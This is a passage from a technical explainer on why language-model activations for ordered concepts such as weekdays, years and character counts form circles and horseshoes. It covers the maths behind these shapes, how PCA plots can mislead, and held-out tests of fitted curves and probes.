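| Weekdays and months | GPT-2 small, layer 7; Mistral 7B, layer 8 | rings | Engels and colleagues |
| Years 1900–1999 | GPT-2 small, layer 7 | open winding curve | Modell and colleagues |
| Colours and dates | OpenAI text embeddings | loops | Modell and colleagues |
| Ages and temperatures | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 | smooth curves | Bhalla and colleagues |
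| Colours | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 | bowl-shaped surface | Bhalla and colleagues |
| Entropy and surprise | layer 21 of 80 | ordered curves | Asvin G. and Lindsey |
| Characters left, next word's length | Claude 3.5 Haiku, about 90% depth | slightly bent | Gurnee and colleagues |

### Why seven days make a circle

Suppose the similarity of two weekday anchors depends only on how many days separate them. The week wraps round, so no two days are more than three days apart. Let s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the inner products of anchors zero, one, two and three days apart. In the matrix of these inner products, with a row and a column for each day in order, each row is the previous day's row shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. A matrix with this pattern is called circulant.

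We can compute PCA from this matrix alone by finding its eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a list of seven numbers, and multiplying it by the matrix only scales it by a constant, the eigenvalue. The days' coordinates along a principal component are the entries of an eigenvector of length 1, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

Number the days j = 0 to 6 and try the list cos(2πmj/7), where m is a whole number. Multiplying it by the matrix gives, for day j,

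s₀·cos(2πmj/7) + Σ sₖ·[cos(2πm(j + k)/7) + cos(2πm(j − k)/7)], with k = 1, 2, 3

The two cosines in the bracket add up to 2·cos(2πmk/7)·cos(2πmj/7), so the result is the original list times

λₘ = s₀ + 2s₁·cos(2πm/7) + 2s₂·cos(4πm/7) + 2s₃·cos(6πm/7)

The cosine list is therefore an eigenvector, and by the same argument the sine list is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. If we plot the cosine list for m = 1 against the sine list, the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle.

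Take similarities of 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so that similarity falls as the days get further apart:

| m | Eigenvalue | Share of the variance around the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | none, because PCA subtracts the mean |
| 1 | 1.43 (twice) | 72% |
| 2 | 0.32 (twice) | 16% |
| 3 | 0.25 (twice) | 12% |

The days lie on a circle of radius 0.64 in the leading pair of dimensions. The remaining 28% of the variance lies in four more dimensions, where the days circle two or three times for each turn of the main circle. A three-dimensional plot therefore shows a ring that rises and falls, like the rings in Mistral 7B.

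The days form a circle in calendar order because neighbouring days are the most similar. If all seven days were equally similar, the six eigenvalues other than the mean's would be equal, and PCA would not single out any plane. If the similarities were 0.6 for days two apart, 0.3 for days three apart and 0.1 for neighbours, the days would still form a circle in the top two components, but in the order Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday.

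### A range with two ends

Now take seven values in a row, such as seven consecutive years, with the same similarities as before and zero for values more than three steps apart. The matrix still has the same number all along each diagonal, but it no longer wraps round, and sines and cosines with whole numbers of turns are no longer its eigenvectors. In the two leading components, the seven values now have the coordinates

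(−0.59, 0.50), (−0.64, 0.15), (−0.42, −0.36), (0, −0.59), (0.42, −0.36), (0.64, 0.15), (0.59, 0.50)

The curve is a horseshoe. The horizontal component runs from the early values to the late ones and explains 42% of the variance. The vertical component separates the middle values from both ends and explains 26%. The ends of the horseshoe curl slightly inwards, so it is easy to mistake for a ring with a gap, which may be why the twentieth-century years looked circular. Engels and colleagues also mention an earlier finding that the numbers from 0 to 100 form a U shape. PCA can produce such arches from data with very little structure, so the shape alone is weak evidence.

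Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, solved the open case exactly for a large number of values whose similarity decays exponentially, as exp(−|Δx|/σ), on a range from −1 to 1. The components are again sines and cosines, but their frequencies are not whole numbers. The leading one is sin(k₁x), where k₁ satisfies

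k₁ = π − arctan(σk₁)

For σ = 1, this gives k₁ ≈ 2.03. The component peaks at x ≈ 0.77 and falls to 90% of its peak by the end of the range, so the ends of the curve curl inwards here too.

This also helps explain why linear probes work on curves, since any steadily rising function, including x itself, is approximately a weighted sum of such waves. Karkada and colleagues prove that a linear probe can recover the value from the leading components, with a squared error roughly inversely proportional to the number of components.

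### Similarity from the training text

Karkada and colleagues trace the similarities to how often words appear near each other. They begin with word embeddings, an older kind of language model that learns one fixed vector per word from counts of nearby pairs. Earlier research by some of the same people had shown that the inner products of these vectors approximate

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

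where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words i and j close together and PᵢPⱼ is what it would be if the words were independent. A pair that occurs twice as often as chance has M = 0.67, and an unrelated pair has M = 0. If the excess over chance depends only on the time between two months, the month part of M is circulant, and the vectors form a circle by the argument above.

In English Wikipedia, the excess does depend mostly on the interval, and it decays roughly exponentially for both months and years. For a cycle, the theory then predicts that the wave with n turns has an amplitude proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²). The curve is therefore never just a flat circle, and in a long cycle the leading pair of waves carries at most about 61% of the variance.

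Karkada and colleagues checked the predicted curves against embeddings trained on 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and against activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. As predicted, the months formed a loop and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve, though the theory predicted the relative sizes of the waves better than their overall scale. In the word embeddings, "May" deviates from the loop because it is also a verb. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, where the heavy coverage of a few years breaks the symmetry. Gemma's activations also deviate from the prediction because the model processes numbers digit by digit, so years with the same final digits have similar activations however far apart they are.

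Embeddings can arrange the months in a circle even when the data holds no direct information about which months belong together. Karkada and colleagues set all co-occurrences between months to the level of chance, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order. Other words supply the information, because "ski" occurs near "December" more than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The circle also appeared in embeddings built from only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without the month pairs, but not when the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. The circle therefore comes from the seasonal vocabulary as a whole, and removing the 144 entries for month pairs from a matrix with 25,000 rows barely changes it.

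The symmetry can't be exact for every model. Modell and colleagues found that in GPT-2, neighbouring years are further apart when they are more recent, but they would be equally far apart if similarity depended only on the interval between them. The two results are not directly comparable, because GPT-2 was trained on different text and Modell and colleagues first passed its activations through a sparse autoencoder.

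### Circles from a shortage of space

A language model has far more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition and have mostly treated the overlap as noise, since an active concept also slightly activates its neighbours. But *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that networks tend to merge correlated concepts into shared principal components. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that this merging can produce the month circle.

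They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, on lists recording which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia. With 1,000 dimensions for 10,000 words, the network has to make words share directions. It rebuilds word i as

ReLU(|wᵢ|²fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

where fⱼ is 1 if word j is present and 0 if not, wⱼ is its direction, bᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The sum over the other words is the overlap. For correlated words the overlap helps: if "December" is present, "Christmas" probably is too, so the network does well to point them in similar directions. The months end up in a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" next to the months in which they are most common. The overlap from all twelve months together nearly cancels out, so a passage that lists the whole year does not wrongly activate "Christmas".

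In this network, the circle depends on having few dimensions. Prieto and colleagues tested this with twelve artificial features correlated in a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it put them in opposite pairs and relied on the ReLU to remove the negative overlap. With twelve, it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. In the Wikipedia network, the months also stopped forming a circle as the number of dimensions grew, but the first ten Roman numerals stayed in order. A penalty on large weights, which is common in training language models, favours the shared arrangement because it needs smaller weights.

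Karkada and colleagues, by contrast, derive the circle for embeddings with as many dimensions as they could use. The results differ because the networks are trained to do different things. A word embedding must reproduce the similarities between words, so the circle is part of its training target regardless of the number of dimensions. An autoencoder only has to reconstruct each word, which it can do without a circle if it has enough dimensions. A language model has to predict the next token, and neither theory establishes which of these two it resembles more.

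Prieto and colleagues also distinguish such circles from arrangements that a network learns because its task requires a numerical value. They trained a small network to give the compass direction from one large American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no cities were correlated in the data, but the network still arranged its city vectors in a map. A linear probe fitted on some of the cities predicted the positions of the others with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy was 98% before any intervention, 93% when only the two map coordinates were kept, and 22% when they were removed.

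For interpolation, the distinction matters more than the shape. A point between Denver and Seattle on the map is another place a city could be, and subtracting coordinates gives a sensible direction from that point. The month circle in the autoencoder, by contrast, comes from twelve words that are each present or absent, and no word has to lie between January and February.

### Ringing

The character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku don't fit the word-pair account directly, because no token means "42 characters so far". Gurnee and colleagues attribute the bending in this case to the need to keep many values apart in few dimensions.

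If the 150 counts lay along a straight line, neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart unless the activations became very large. The model also rescales activations between layers, which preserves mainly their direction, and the directions of points on a line span at most 180°, or about 1.2° per count. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would separate them but would take 150 dimensions. A curve that winds through six dimensions needs far fewer, while keeping the activations at similar lengths and being long enough to keep neighbouring counts distinct.

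The cost is ringing, in which similarity oscillates with distance along the curve instead of fading to zero. Counts close together are similar, counts further apart have negative similarity, and counts further still are positively similar again. A simple case shows why. Suppose many values lie around a circle and ideally each would be similar only to itself. This takes one dimension per value. With room for only five, the best approximation keeps the mean and the two slowest pairs of waves, and the similarity of two values at an angle θ becomes

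(1 + 2·cos θ + 2·cos 2θ) / 5

This is 1 at θ = 0 and falls to zero at 72°. It then reaches −0.25 at about 104°, returns to zero at 144° and rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. The missing fast waves would have cancelled these bumps.

Gurnee and colleagues call the rippled curve optimal because, by a standard theorem, keeping the leading eigenvectors matches the desired similarities as closely as any arrangement in so few dimensions can. They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracting its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelling all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same ringing. On an ordinary sphere, they formed a curve like the seam of a baseball, which resembles the curves Modell and colleagues report for colours, years and dates. But Gurnee and colleagues chose the desired similarities and the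 forces, so the result is optimal for those choices and doesn't show that training optimises for the same things.

### The continuous correspondence hypothesis

Modell and colleagues start from the concept instead of the data, and treat it as a set of values with a distance between any two of them. The distance between years x and y is |x − y|, and the distance between two calendar dates is measured the shorter way round the year. Their continuous correspondence hypothesis is that each value z corresponds to exactly one direction φ(z) in activation space, that different values have different directions, and that nearby values have nearby directions.

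The hypothesis assumes that an activation is a sum of separate parts, as in the broader linear hypothesis, and that every input involving the concept has a definite value for it. The set of values must be closed and bounded, such as the numbers from 0 to 100 rather than all numbers. The direction for each value must depend only on that value, not on the rest of the input. Under these assumptions, values that form a loop are represented by a loop in activation space, though it can bend and stretch in any way.

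Modell and colleagues also assume that, for nearby values a distance d apart, the cosine similarity of their directions is a smooth function g(d²). Because the directions have length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2g(d²), or about −2g′(0)·d² for small d. Distance along the curve is then proportional to distance between values, and one can test this with real activations.

This is hard to reconcile with the exponential similarity that Karkada and colleagues found in text. If similarity falls as exp(−d/σ), the squared gap is proportional to d rather than d², so halving the interval reduces the gap only to 71% of its original size. A curve that behaved like this at every scale would be infinitely long and have no definite direction anywhere. It becomes smooth only when the fastest waves are missing, as they are in a space with few dimensions. The text doesn't show whether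 the pattern continues at finer scales, because its words name only whole months and years. So the smoothness that an analyst assumes between anchors doesn't follow from the statistics that put the anchors in order.

Modell and colleagues also suggest why bending would be useful. The next layer mostly takes weighted sums of activations. If the activations lie on a straight line, a weighted sum can only rise or fall with the value, so it can't pick out the middle of the range. On the horseshoe above, the vertical coordinate is a weighted sum that can. A curve that bends into more dimensions lets weighted sums express more functions of the value, and polynomials of order p need about p + 2 dimensions.

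### What the accounts leave out

The theory of word pairs gives each word one fixed vector, but a language model changes a word's activations according to context. Karkada and colleagues report that in Gemma 2 2B, "May" is out of place in the circle of months when it appears alone, and remains so through the layers. When it follows "The month of the year is", it moves towards its place in the circle from layer to layer. They say that their theory does not explain this.

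Entropy poses a problem for the continuous correspondence hypothesis. Asvin G. and Lindsey compared a model reading its own replies with the same model reading another model's replies, in the same chat format. The entropy anchors lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces in the two cases, so the same entropy corresponded to different directions. The hypothesis could still hold if "entropy in my own text" and "entropy in someone else's" count as two concepts, but it has no rule for when to split a concept this way.

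Accounts based on training data have even more trouble explaining geometry that a model learns within a single prompt. For example, the random walks over a grid of nouns that Wurgaft and colleagues used had no counterpart in the training text. Karkada and colleagues suggest that a model may count co-occurrences within the prompt and then do something close to the factorisation that produces word embeddings. In their equations, a grid with exponentially decaying similarity keeps its shape in the centre and distorts at the edges, which matches what other researchers had seen in language models given such walks. They offer this as a hypothesis and have not identified a mechanism inside a model that carries it out.

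## How are the curves drawn, and how can the pictures mislead?

Researchers usually fit an activation curve in dozens of dimensions or more and then draw it in three. Wurgaft and colleagues plot their weekday, month, letter and age curves on the first three principal components. One public tool for Llama 3 8B fits a spline through the anchors in 64 dimensions, computes 300 points along it and projects those points with PCA. The projected points look like a continuous line, but in a weekday plot only seven places on the line are averages of real activations.

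### Fitting before or after projection

Projecting onto three components keeps three coordinates of each point and drops the rest. If each anchor's intrinsic coordinate is fixed, for example by spacing the days of the week one seventh of the loop apart, fitting the spline before or after projection gives the same drawing. This is because the spline's weights on the anchors depend only on the intrinsic coordinates, which projection doesn't change.

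The drawings differ when the coordinates come from distances between the anchors, because projection changes those distances. For example, anchors at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 5) have gaps of 1 and 5.1 in the full plane. A natural spline with these gaps has the value 2.14 in the first dimension halfway between the second and third anchors, so it overshoots the third anchor and then turns back. If the anchors are first projected onto that dimension, they are at 0, 1 and 2 with equal gaps. The spline is then a straight line with the value 1.5 at the same place, which makes a tidier drawing but doesn't show the curve in activation space.

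A curve fitted in three dimensions also has no coordinates in the remaining dimensions, so it can't supply a full activation for steering, and lengths measured along it are too short.

### What averaging hides

The analyst also has to choose which points to run PCA on. PCA on the anchors finds the directions in which the averages differ most, while PCA on all the activations finds the directions in which individual activations differ most, even if those differences are unrelated to the variable.

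Suppose the seven weekday anchors form a ring of radius 1, and each is the average of 1,000 activations that scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each of 100 dimensions. Averaging removes nearly all the scatter, so a plot of the anchors would show a clean ring, and two principal components would account for over 99% of the variance among them. The plot would not show that the same two components account for only 12% of the variance among the individual activations, or that a typical activation lies three times the ring's radius from its own anchor.

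*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) runs PCA on averages and acknowledges that a high share of variance among the averages is necessary but not sufficient for individual activations to lie near a curve. The activations for one value could still form several separate clusters.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) provides a real example by repeating the character-count experiment on open models, with text wrapped at 150 characters. In Gemma-3-4B, three components account for 98.2% of the variance among the averages, the highest share of the seven models in the paper's summary. But a linear probe that predicts the count from individual activations in the same layer has an R² of only 0.49. In Gemma-2-9B, three components account for 93.9%, yet the probe's R² is 0.87. The shape of the curve could explain part of the difference, since a linear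 probe needs a direction in which the count rises steadily. Either way, the share of variance among the averages is a poor guide to how precisely one activation encodes the count.

Gurnee and colleagues trained a classifier on Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations to pick the right character count from 150 options, and it was typically off by five. An activation for a count of 42 is therefore easy to confuse with one for 37 or 47, although a plot of averages shows 42 as a single point.

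PCA on all activations has the opposite weakness: it can miss the variable when unrelated variation pushes it out of the leading components. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares short-term and long-term choices. With one set of prompts, the two kinds separated clearly in the PCA plot, mainly because they used different words. With a second set, where the distinction was implicit, the plot did not separate them, but a probe distinguished them with 99.2% accuracy.

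### Other ways to draw the points

| Method | Starts from | Preserves as well as it can |
|---|---|---|
| PCA on anchors | average activations | straight-line distances between averages |
| PCA on all activations | individual activations | straight-line distances between activations |
| Multidimensional scaling | any table of distances | the distances in the table |
| Intensive PCA | output distributions | how little the distributions overlap |
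| Kernel PCA of probes | probe vectors | angles between the directions used for reading |

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) places points on a page so that the distances between them match a table of distances. When these are straight-line distances between anchors, classical MDS reproduces PCA on the anchors exactly. Wurgaft and colleagues also apply MDS to arc lengths. For the car in the valley, arc lengths produce a neat line with the positions in the right order, while straight-line distances produce a tangle.

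However, the neat line is guaranteed. Along an open curve, the distance from the first anchor to the third is the sum of the two gaps between them. Points with this property always fit on a straight line, in the order the analyst joined them. A spline through random points, joined in any order, would give an equally neat line. Arc lengths around a closed curve likewise produce a ring. Such a picture shows how the anchors are spaced along the curve, but it isn't evidence for their order.

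A flat picture can't preserve all the distances around a loop. If the seven days of the week are spaced one unit apart around the loop, classical MDS draws neighbouring days 1.34 units apart and days three steps apart at 3.02 units, so it stretches the short distances by about a third and hardly changes the long ones.

The tangle is more informative than the neat line because straight-line distances don't depend on the order the analyst chose. The car's curve folds back on itself, with activations for frames near the wall at −1.2 close to those for frames near the goal at about 0.4. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute this to both sets of frames being visually distinctive. The PCA plot therefore shows a closed curve even though the valley has two ends, and straight-line distances between activations correlate at only 0.06 with distances along the behaviour curve.

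Sarfati and colleagues use intensive PCA, a method from 2019, for output distributions. It treats −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) as the squared distance between two probability distributions p and q. This distance has no upper limit, unlike the Hellinger distance, which can't exceed 1 and so makes all distributions that barely overlap appear about equally far apart.

This choice affects whether the outputs appear to bend. In the experiment with lists of random numbers, the nine normal distributions have a standard deviation of 100 and means from 300 to 700. By the Hellinger distance, neighbouring distributions are 0.18 apart and the two end ones are 0.93 apart. The eight steps between neighbours add up to 1.40, which is more than 0.93, so the distributions lie on a curve. For normal distributions with equal standard deviations s and means a distance m apart, the logarithm gives a squared distance of m²/8s²,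 so the distance is proportional to m. If the model reproduced the nine distributions perfectly, intensive PCA on those nine alone would therefore put them on a straight line. However, the squared distance along some of the axes in intensive PCA can be negative, so points that look far apart may be close.

Sarfati and colleagues used kernel PCA to turn the similarities between their nine probe vectors into positions. Two means are therefore close together in the picture if their probe vectors point in similar directions, wherever the activations themselves are. They also report how much variance each number of components covers. The number of dimensions needed grows from layer to layer and drops at the last one. For Claude's character counts, six components cover 82% of the variance of the probe vectors and 95% for the anchors, so a plot of the probe vectors can't replace a plot of the anchors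 there either.

### False crossings and missing bends

The curve (sin t, sin 2t, cos t) looks like a figure of eight when viewed along its third axis, but the two strands that appear to cross are two units apart along that axis. Rotating the plot reveals this gap. If the gap lay in a fourth component, no rotation of a three-dimensional plot would reveal it, and the analyst would have to measure the distance in the full space.

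Two-component plots can also hide bends. In the plots that Engels and colleagues drew for Mistral 7B, the weekday and month rings look like slightly uneven circles because they rise and fall along the third component. Modell and colleagues plot individual points in three components from two angles, which makes such errors easier to notice. They checked the order of the twentieth-century years in GPT-2 by calculation rather than by eye. They linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours, then ranked the activations by the length of the shortest path through these links from the average activation for 1900. The ranking had a Spearman correlation above 0.99 with calendar order.

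Projection also shrinks some distances more than others. In the earlier example with similarities of 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the two leading components account for 72% of the variance. In a plot of those components, neighbouring days appear at 62% of their true distance and days three apart at 93%. The gaps between neighbouring anchors therefore look smaller than they are, and seem easier to bridge.

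The direction in which a curve turns on a plot has no meaning. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and flipping one component turns a clockwise curve into an anticlockwise one. T-Tech found that the character-count curve turns anticlockwise in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B but clockwise in Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2, and concluded that the direction depends on the model. The software's choice of signs could equally explain the difference.

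### Horseshoes and phantom waves

*Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) studies an arch that statisticians had seen in data from archaeology, ecology and psychology. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes use the 2005 voting record of 401 members of the US House of Representatives as their example. They defined the distance d between two members as the share of 669 votes on which the two disagreed. Because such distances are most reliable when small, they replaced d with 1 − exp(−d), which levels off for members who are far apart. Multidimensional scaling then produced two horseshoes, one for each party.

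To explain the shape, they worked out what happens to points evenly spaced along a line, at positions x from 0 to 1. With all the true distances, MDS recovers the line. With the levelled-off distances, the first two coordinates are approximately proportional to

sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½))

The first coordinate is a little over half a wave and the second is about one full wave, so plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe. The order of the points along the horseshoe is real, and in the voting data it mostly agreed with published ratings of how liberal each member was. But the second coordinate appears because the method treats all members who are far apart as about equally far apart, so it doesn't measure a second political dimension.

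PCA on activations, by contrast, only rotates the points and drops coordinates, so it can hide a bend but can't create one. If the anchors form a horseshoe in the plot, they do bend in activation space. But readers can still be misled if they take the bend as a sign of something specific about the model, since almost any smoothly ordered data would produce it. Karkada and colleagues, for example, derive such waves from word statistics alone.

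PCA can produce a smooth curve even from a random walk. Suppose a point starts anywhere in a space with thousands of dimensions and takes many steps, each in a random direction. PCA on its path gives the coordinates cos πx, cos 2πx, cos 3πx and so on, where x is the fraction of the walk completed. The first component accounts for 6/π², or 61%, of the variance, and the first three for 83%. A plot of the first two is a smooth arch with every step in order.

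Neuroscientists have run into the same problem. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) demonstrates that smooth signals, or copies of one signal shifted in time, give wave-shaped principal components even if nothing in the data oscillates. Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss this result in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* and add that very different data can have the same principal components. Their examples are a single cloud of points, a few separate clusters and the outline of a dinosaur. Konstantin (2012) gives an example that is easy to reproduce. He made a list by repeating each of 50 random numbers five times, then made 1,000 copies of it, each circularly shifted by a random amount. The leading components of these copies are a sine and a cosine, though the original list contains no wave.

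T-Tech measured the angle of the character-count averages around the plane of the first two components and fitted a steady rotation to it. The fitted period was about 155 positions in three of the models and 177 in GPT-2, and T-Tech noted that 155 matches the length of the lines. But fitting a rotation in the same way to the two waves that Diaconis and colleagues derived would give a period about 1.2 times the length of the range for any variable, or roughly 180 for a line of 150 characters. A period close to the line length is therefore weak evidence that the model counts by rotation.

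### What a figure should report

A reader can only judge a drawn curve if the figure or its caption supplies the following:

- the share of variance that each drawn component accounts for, and whether PCA used the anchors or all the activations
- the individual activations as well as their averages
- the number of anchors and of prompts behind each one, with the anchors marked on the curve
- the same plot with shuffled labels or from an untrained model, at the same scale

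The share of variance is hard to interpret without the number of anchors. Seven anchors that are all equally far apart span six equivalent directions, so any three components account for 50% of the variance. For twelve such anchors the figure is 27%, and for 91 it is 3%. A stricter comparison for an ordered sequence is the random walk, where the figure is 83%. T-Tech's GPT-2 curve is below that, at 78.8%.

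Marking the anchors matters because a solid line looks like a dense row of observations. A dashed line between marked anchors would be more accurate, unless individual activations fill the gaps. Readers can't tell whether they do from the shape of the curve.

To shuffle labels, the analyst assigns the answers to the prompts at random and recomputes the averages. Each anchor is then the average of a random mix of prompts, so all the anchors move close to the overall mean. The spline still joins them into a loop, and plotting software that rescales its axes automatically would enlarge this loop to the size of the real one, so the two plots need a common scale. Shuffling only the labels of the finished anchors is a weaker control, because the points stay in place and only the order in which the line joins them changes.

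Shuffling the labels can't show that a pattern comes from training. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports probe accuracies of about 80% to 99% with real labels and about 50% with shuffled ones, and concludes that the model has learned the distinction. But different words produce different activations in an untrained network too, so a probe might also beat chance there. Repeating the analysis on an untrained model tests for this. This check is especially useful for character counts, because the amount of preceding text changes steadily along a line and could produce a smooth curve without any learning.

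None of the curve plots discussed here clearly meets the whole list. T-Tech reports variance for every model and plots components four to six next to the first three, but it plots only averages and has no shuffled or untrained control. Its GPT-2 results partly make up for the missing control, because they show that the procedure doesn't produce a clean picture from every model. Only 58% of steps in the GPT-2 curve turned in the main direction, compared with 99% in Llama 3.1 8B. Modell and colleagues show individual points, but their captions don't give shares of variance, and neither do those of Wurgaft and colleagues' weekday and month plots. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) includes a shuffled control, in which its proposed shapes fit much worse. The temporal-preference study combines individual activations, a share of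 variance and shuffled labels, but its variable has only two values, so there is no curve to draw.

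## Does the curve predict values and distances it was not fitted to?

Researchers can test a fitted curve without changing anything inside the network by checking whether it predicts an average activation left out of the fit, and whether distances along it match distances measured another way. A close fit to the points it was fitted to is not evidence for the curve, because an exact spline passes through any set of points, even random ones. A smoothing spline can miss those points, but the analyst can make the misses arbitrarily small by lowering the penalty on bending.

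### Leaving an anchor out

In a held-out test, the analyst removes one anchor, refits the curve through the others, and compares the curve at the missing coordinate with the true average. If Monday is missing from seven evenly spaced weekdays, the periodic spline predicts

σ(Mon) ≈ 0.74[c(Sun) + c(Tue)] − 0.31[c(Sat) + c(Wed)] + 0.06[c(Fri) + c(Thu)]

The size of the error depends on how the days are arranged. The table gives the error as a multiple of the true Monday anchor's distance from the centre of the seven anchors, alongside the errors of two cruder guesses.

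| Arrangement of the seven days | Spline | Midpoint of Sunday and Tuesday | Average of the other six days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, even circle | 0.05 | 0.38 | 1.17 |
| Similarities of 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for days zero to three apart | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.17 |
| All days equally far apart | 1.64 | 1.32 | 1.17 |

When all seven days are equally far apart, their positions have no order, but a spline through them still forms a closed loop. A spline fitted without one day predicts that day worse than a plain average does, so the held-out test detects the lack of order.

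The similarities in the middle row produce an ordered ring in the two leading principal components, and within that plane the spline places Monday to within 5% of the ring's radius. In the full space, its error is about as large as Monday's distance from the centre. The remaining 28% of the variance lies in faster waves, which change too much from one day to the next for the neighbouring days to predict them, and the spline's large weights amplify the error. An analyst who scores the test only in the plotted plane could therefore report success despite the large error in the full space.

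The spacing of the anchors matters too. Suppose a curve of character counts makes one full turn every 75 characters. If one count is missing, the straight midpoint of its two neighbours is off by only 0.4% of the radius, so nearly any method would pass. Removing 19 counts in a row raises the midpoint's error to 33%, which leaves room for a spline to do better. The true average is also uncertain. The distance between the averages of two random halves of its prompts gives a rough idea of how small an error to expect.

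Accurately predicting Monday's activations from those of the other days would show that the activations change smoothly over steps of two days. It wouldn't show what lies between Monday and Tuesday, since no day exists there to test against.

### Recovering a probe from its neighbours

Sarfati and colleagues ran a related test on the probes that tell their lists of random numbers apart by mean, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. After about 100 numbers, Llama 3.2 1B's predictions for the next number closely follow the distribution behind the list. The researchers took activations at the commas between the numbers, where the model is about to predict a number, and trained a classifier at each of the 16 layers. The classifier computes

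z = Wx

where x is the activation and W has one row of weights w for each mean. The row with the highest score gives the answer. They trained on 80% of the activations and tested on the rest.

Accuracy rose from 87% at layer 0 to 99% at layer 15, compared with 11% for guessing. 99% is about the highest accuracy possible with lists this short. The average of 100 such numbers has a standard error of 10, so even a classifier that computed each average exactly would confuse about 1% of lists with ones whose mean is 50 away. Because these scores are for individual activations, the separation between the nine means is not just a product of averaging.

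The researchers then estimated the probe vector for 350 from those for 300 and 400. After scaling each vector to length 1, the simplest estimate is

w̃₃₅₀ = ½(w₃₀₀ + w₄₀₀)

They report that vectors interpolated this way resemble the trained ones, and conclude that the probes form a coherent family instead of nine unrelated classifiers. For comparison, they note that two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions have a cosine similarity of 0, give or take 0.02.

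Random vectors are too easy to beat. If the probe for 350 has a cosine similarity of a with each neighbour, and the neighbours have a similarity of b with each other, then its similarity to their midpoint is

a·√(2/(1 + b))

With a = 0.5 and b = 0, the cosine similarity is already 0.71. The researchers had already shown that neighbouring probes are alike, and that alone would put the value far above 0.02. The shortfall from 1 is more informative because it measures the part of the middle probe that its neighbours lack. The similarities also depend on an offset that the classifier's predictions don't determine, since adding the same vector to all nine rows changes every cosine but no prediction.

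Sarfati and colleagues list four ways to interpolate, and three of them coincide at the midpoint. Spherical interpolation, which moves along an arc between the two vectors, gives both neighbours equal weight there and so has the same direction as the plain average. The kernel method uses the table G of similarities between all the probes and computes the weights as

G⁻¹·½(G₃₀₀ + G₄₀₀)

where G₃₀₀ and G₄₀₀ are the columns for the two neighbours. Multiplying by the inverse undoes G and leaves a weight of ½ on each neighbour, unless the analyst adds a correction to stabilise the inverse. Agreement between these three methods would therefore be no extra evidence.

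It is also not a strict held-out test, because a single classifier was trained on all nine means. The training that produced the vectors for 300 and 400 therefore included lists with a mean of 350. A stricter version would train a classifier on eight means, construct the ninth vector from its neighbours, and check whether that vector picks out lists with the ninth mean.

### Why a probe is not an activation

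A success with probes doesn't carry over to activations, because a probe vector is a set of weights for reading an activation and not a state of the network. In an idealised case the two have an exact relation. If the activations for every mean scatter around their anchor in the same bell-shaped way, with covariance matrix S, the best classifier has the weights

w(μ) = S⁻¹c(μ)

apart from a shift common to all the means. Multiplying by S⁻¹ stretches the directions in which activations scatter little.

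Anchors can be easy to interpolate even when their probe vectors are not. For example, three anchors at (−1, 0), (0, 0.1) and (1, 0) are nearly in line, and the midpoint of the outer two misses the middle one by only 0.1. If the scatter is 1 in the first dimension and 0.1 in the second, the probe vectors are (−1, 0), (0, 10) and (1, 0). The midpoint of the outer two is then zero, which has no direction and so can't replace the middle probe. The opposite can also happen. Sarfati and colleagues describe activations that lie on a spiral surface and whose class depends only on their position along its axis. All the probe vectors then lie along one line and are easy to interpolate, however much the activations wind.

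Another of their results seems to bear more directly on the activations. They trained a probe at layer 0 to separate means of 300 and 350, then applied it to 350 and 400, 400 and 450, and so on. Its accuracy fell with distance, at a rate that matched the drop in similarity between probe vectors. They take this as a sign of curvature, since a direction that separates means at one end of a bent curve may not separate them at the other.

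But a fixed threshold would produce a similar drop on a straight line. Suppose the activations moved along a line in exact proportion to the mean, and the probe divided them at 325. Lists with means of 600 and 650 would all be above the threshold, so the probe would assign them all to the higher class and get half right. A test that separates bending from this effect would have to move the threshold for each pair of means, or count how often a list with the higher mean gets the higher score. On a straight line, that count would stay high for every pair.

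### Two curves do not add up to a surface

Sarfati and colleagues also made a prediction about anchors outside the fit, and it failed. Besides the curve for the mean at a standard deviation of 100, they fitted one for the standard deviation, from 20 to 200, at a mean of 500. If the two quantities have separate effects on the activation, the anchor for any combination should be

c̃(μ, s) = c(500, 100) + [c₁(μ) − c₁(500)] + [c₂(s) − c₂(100)]

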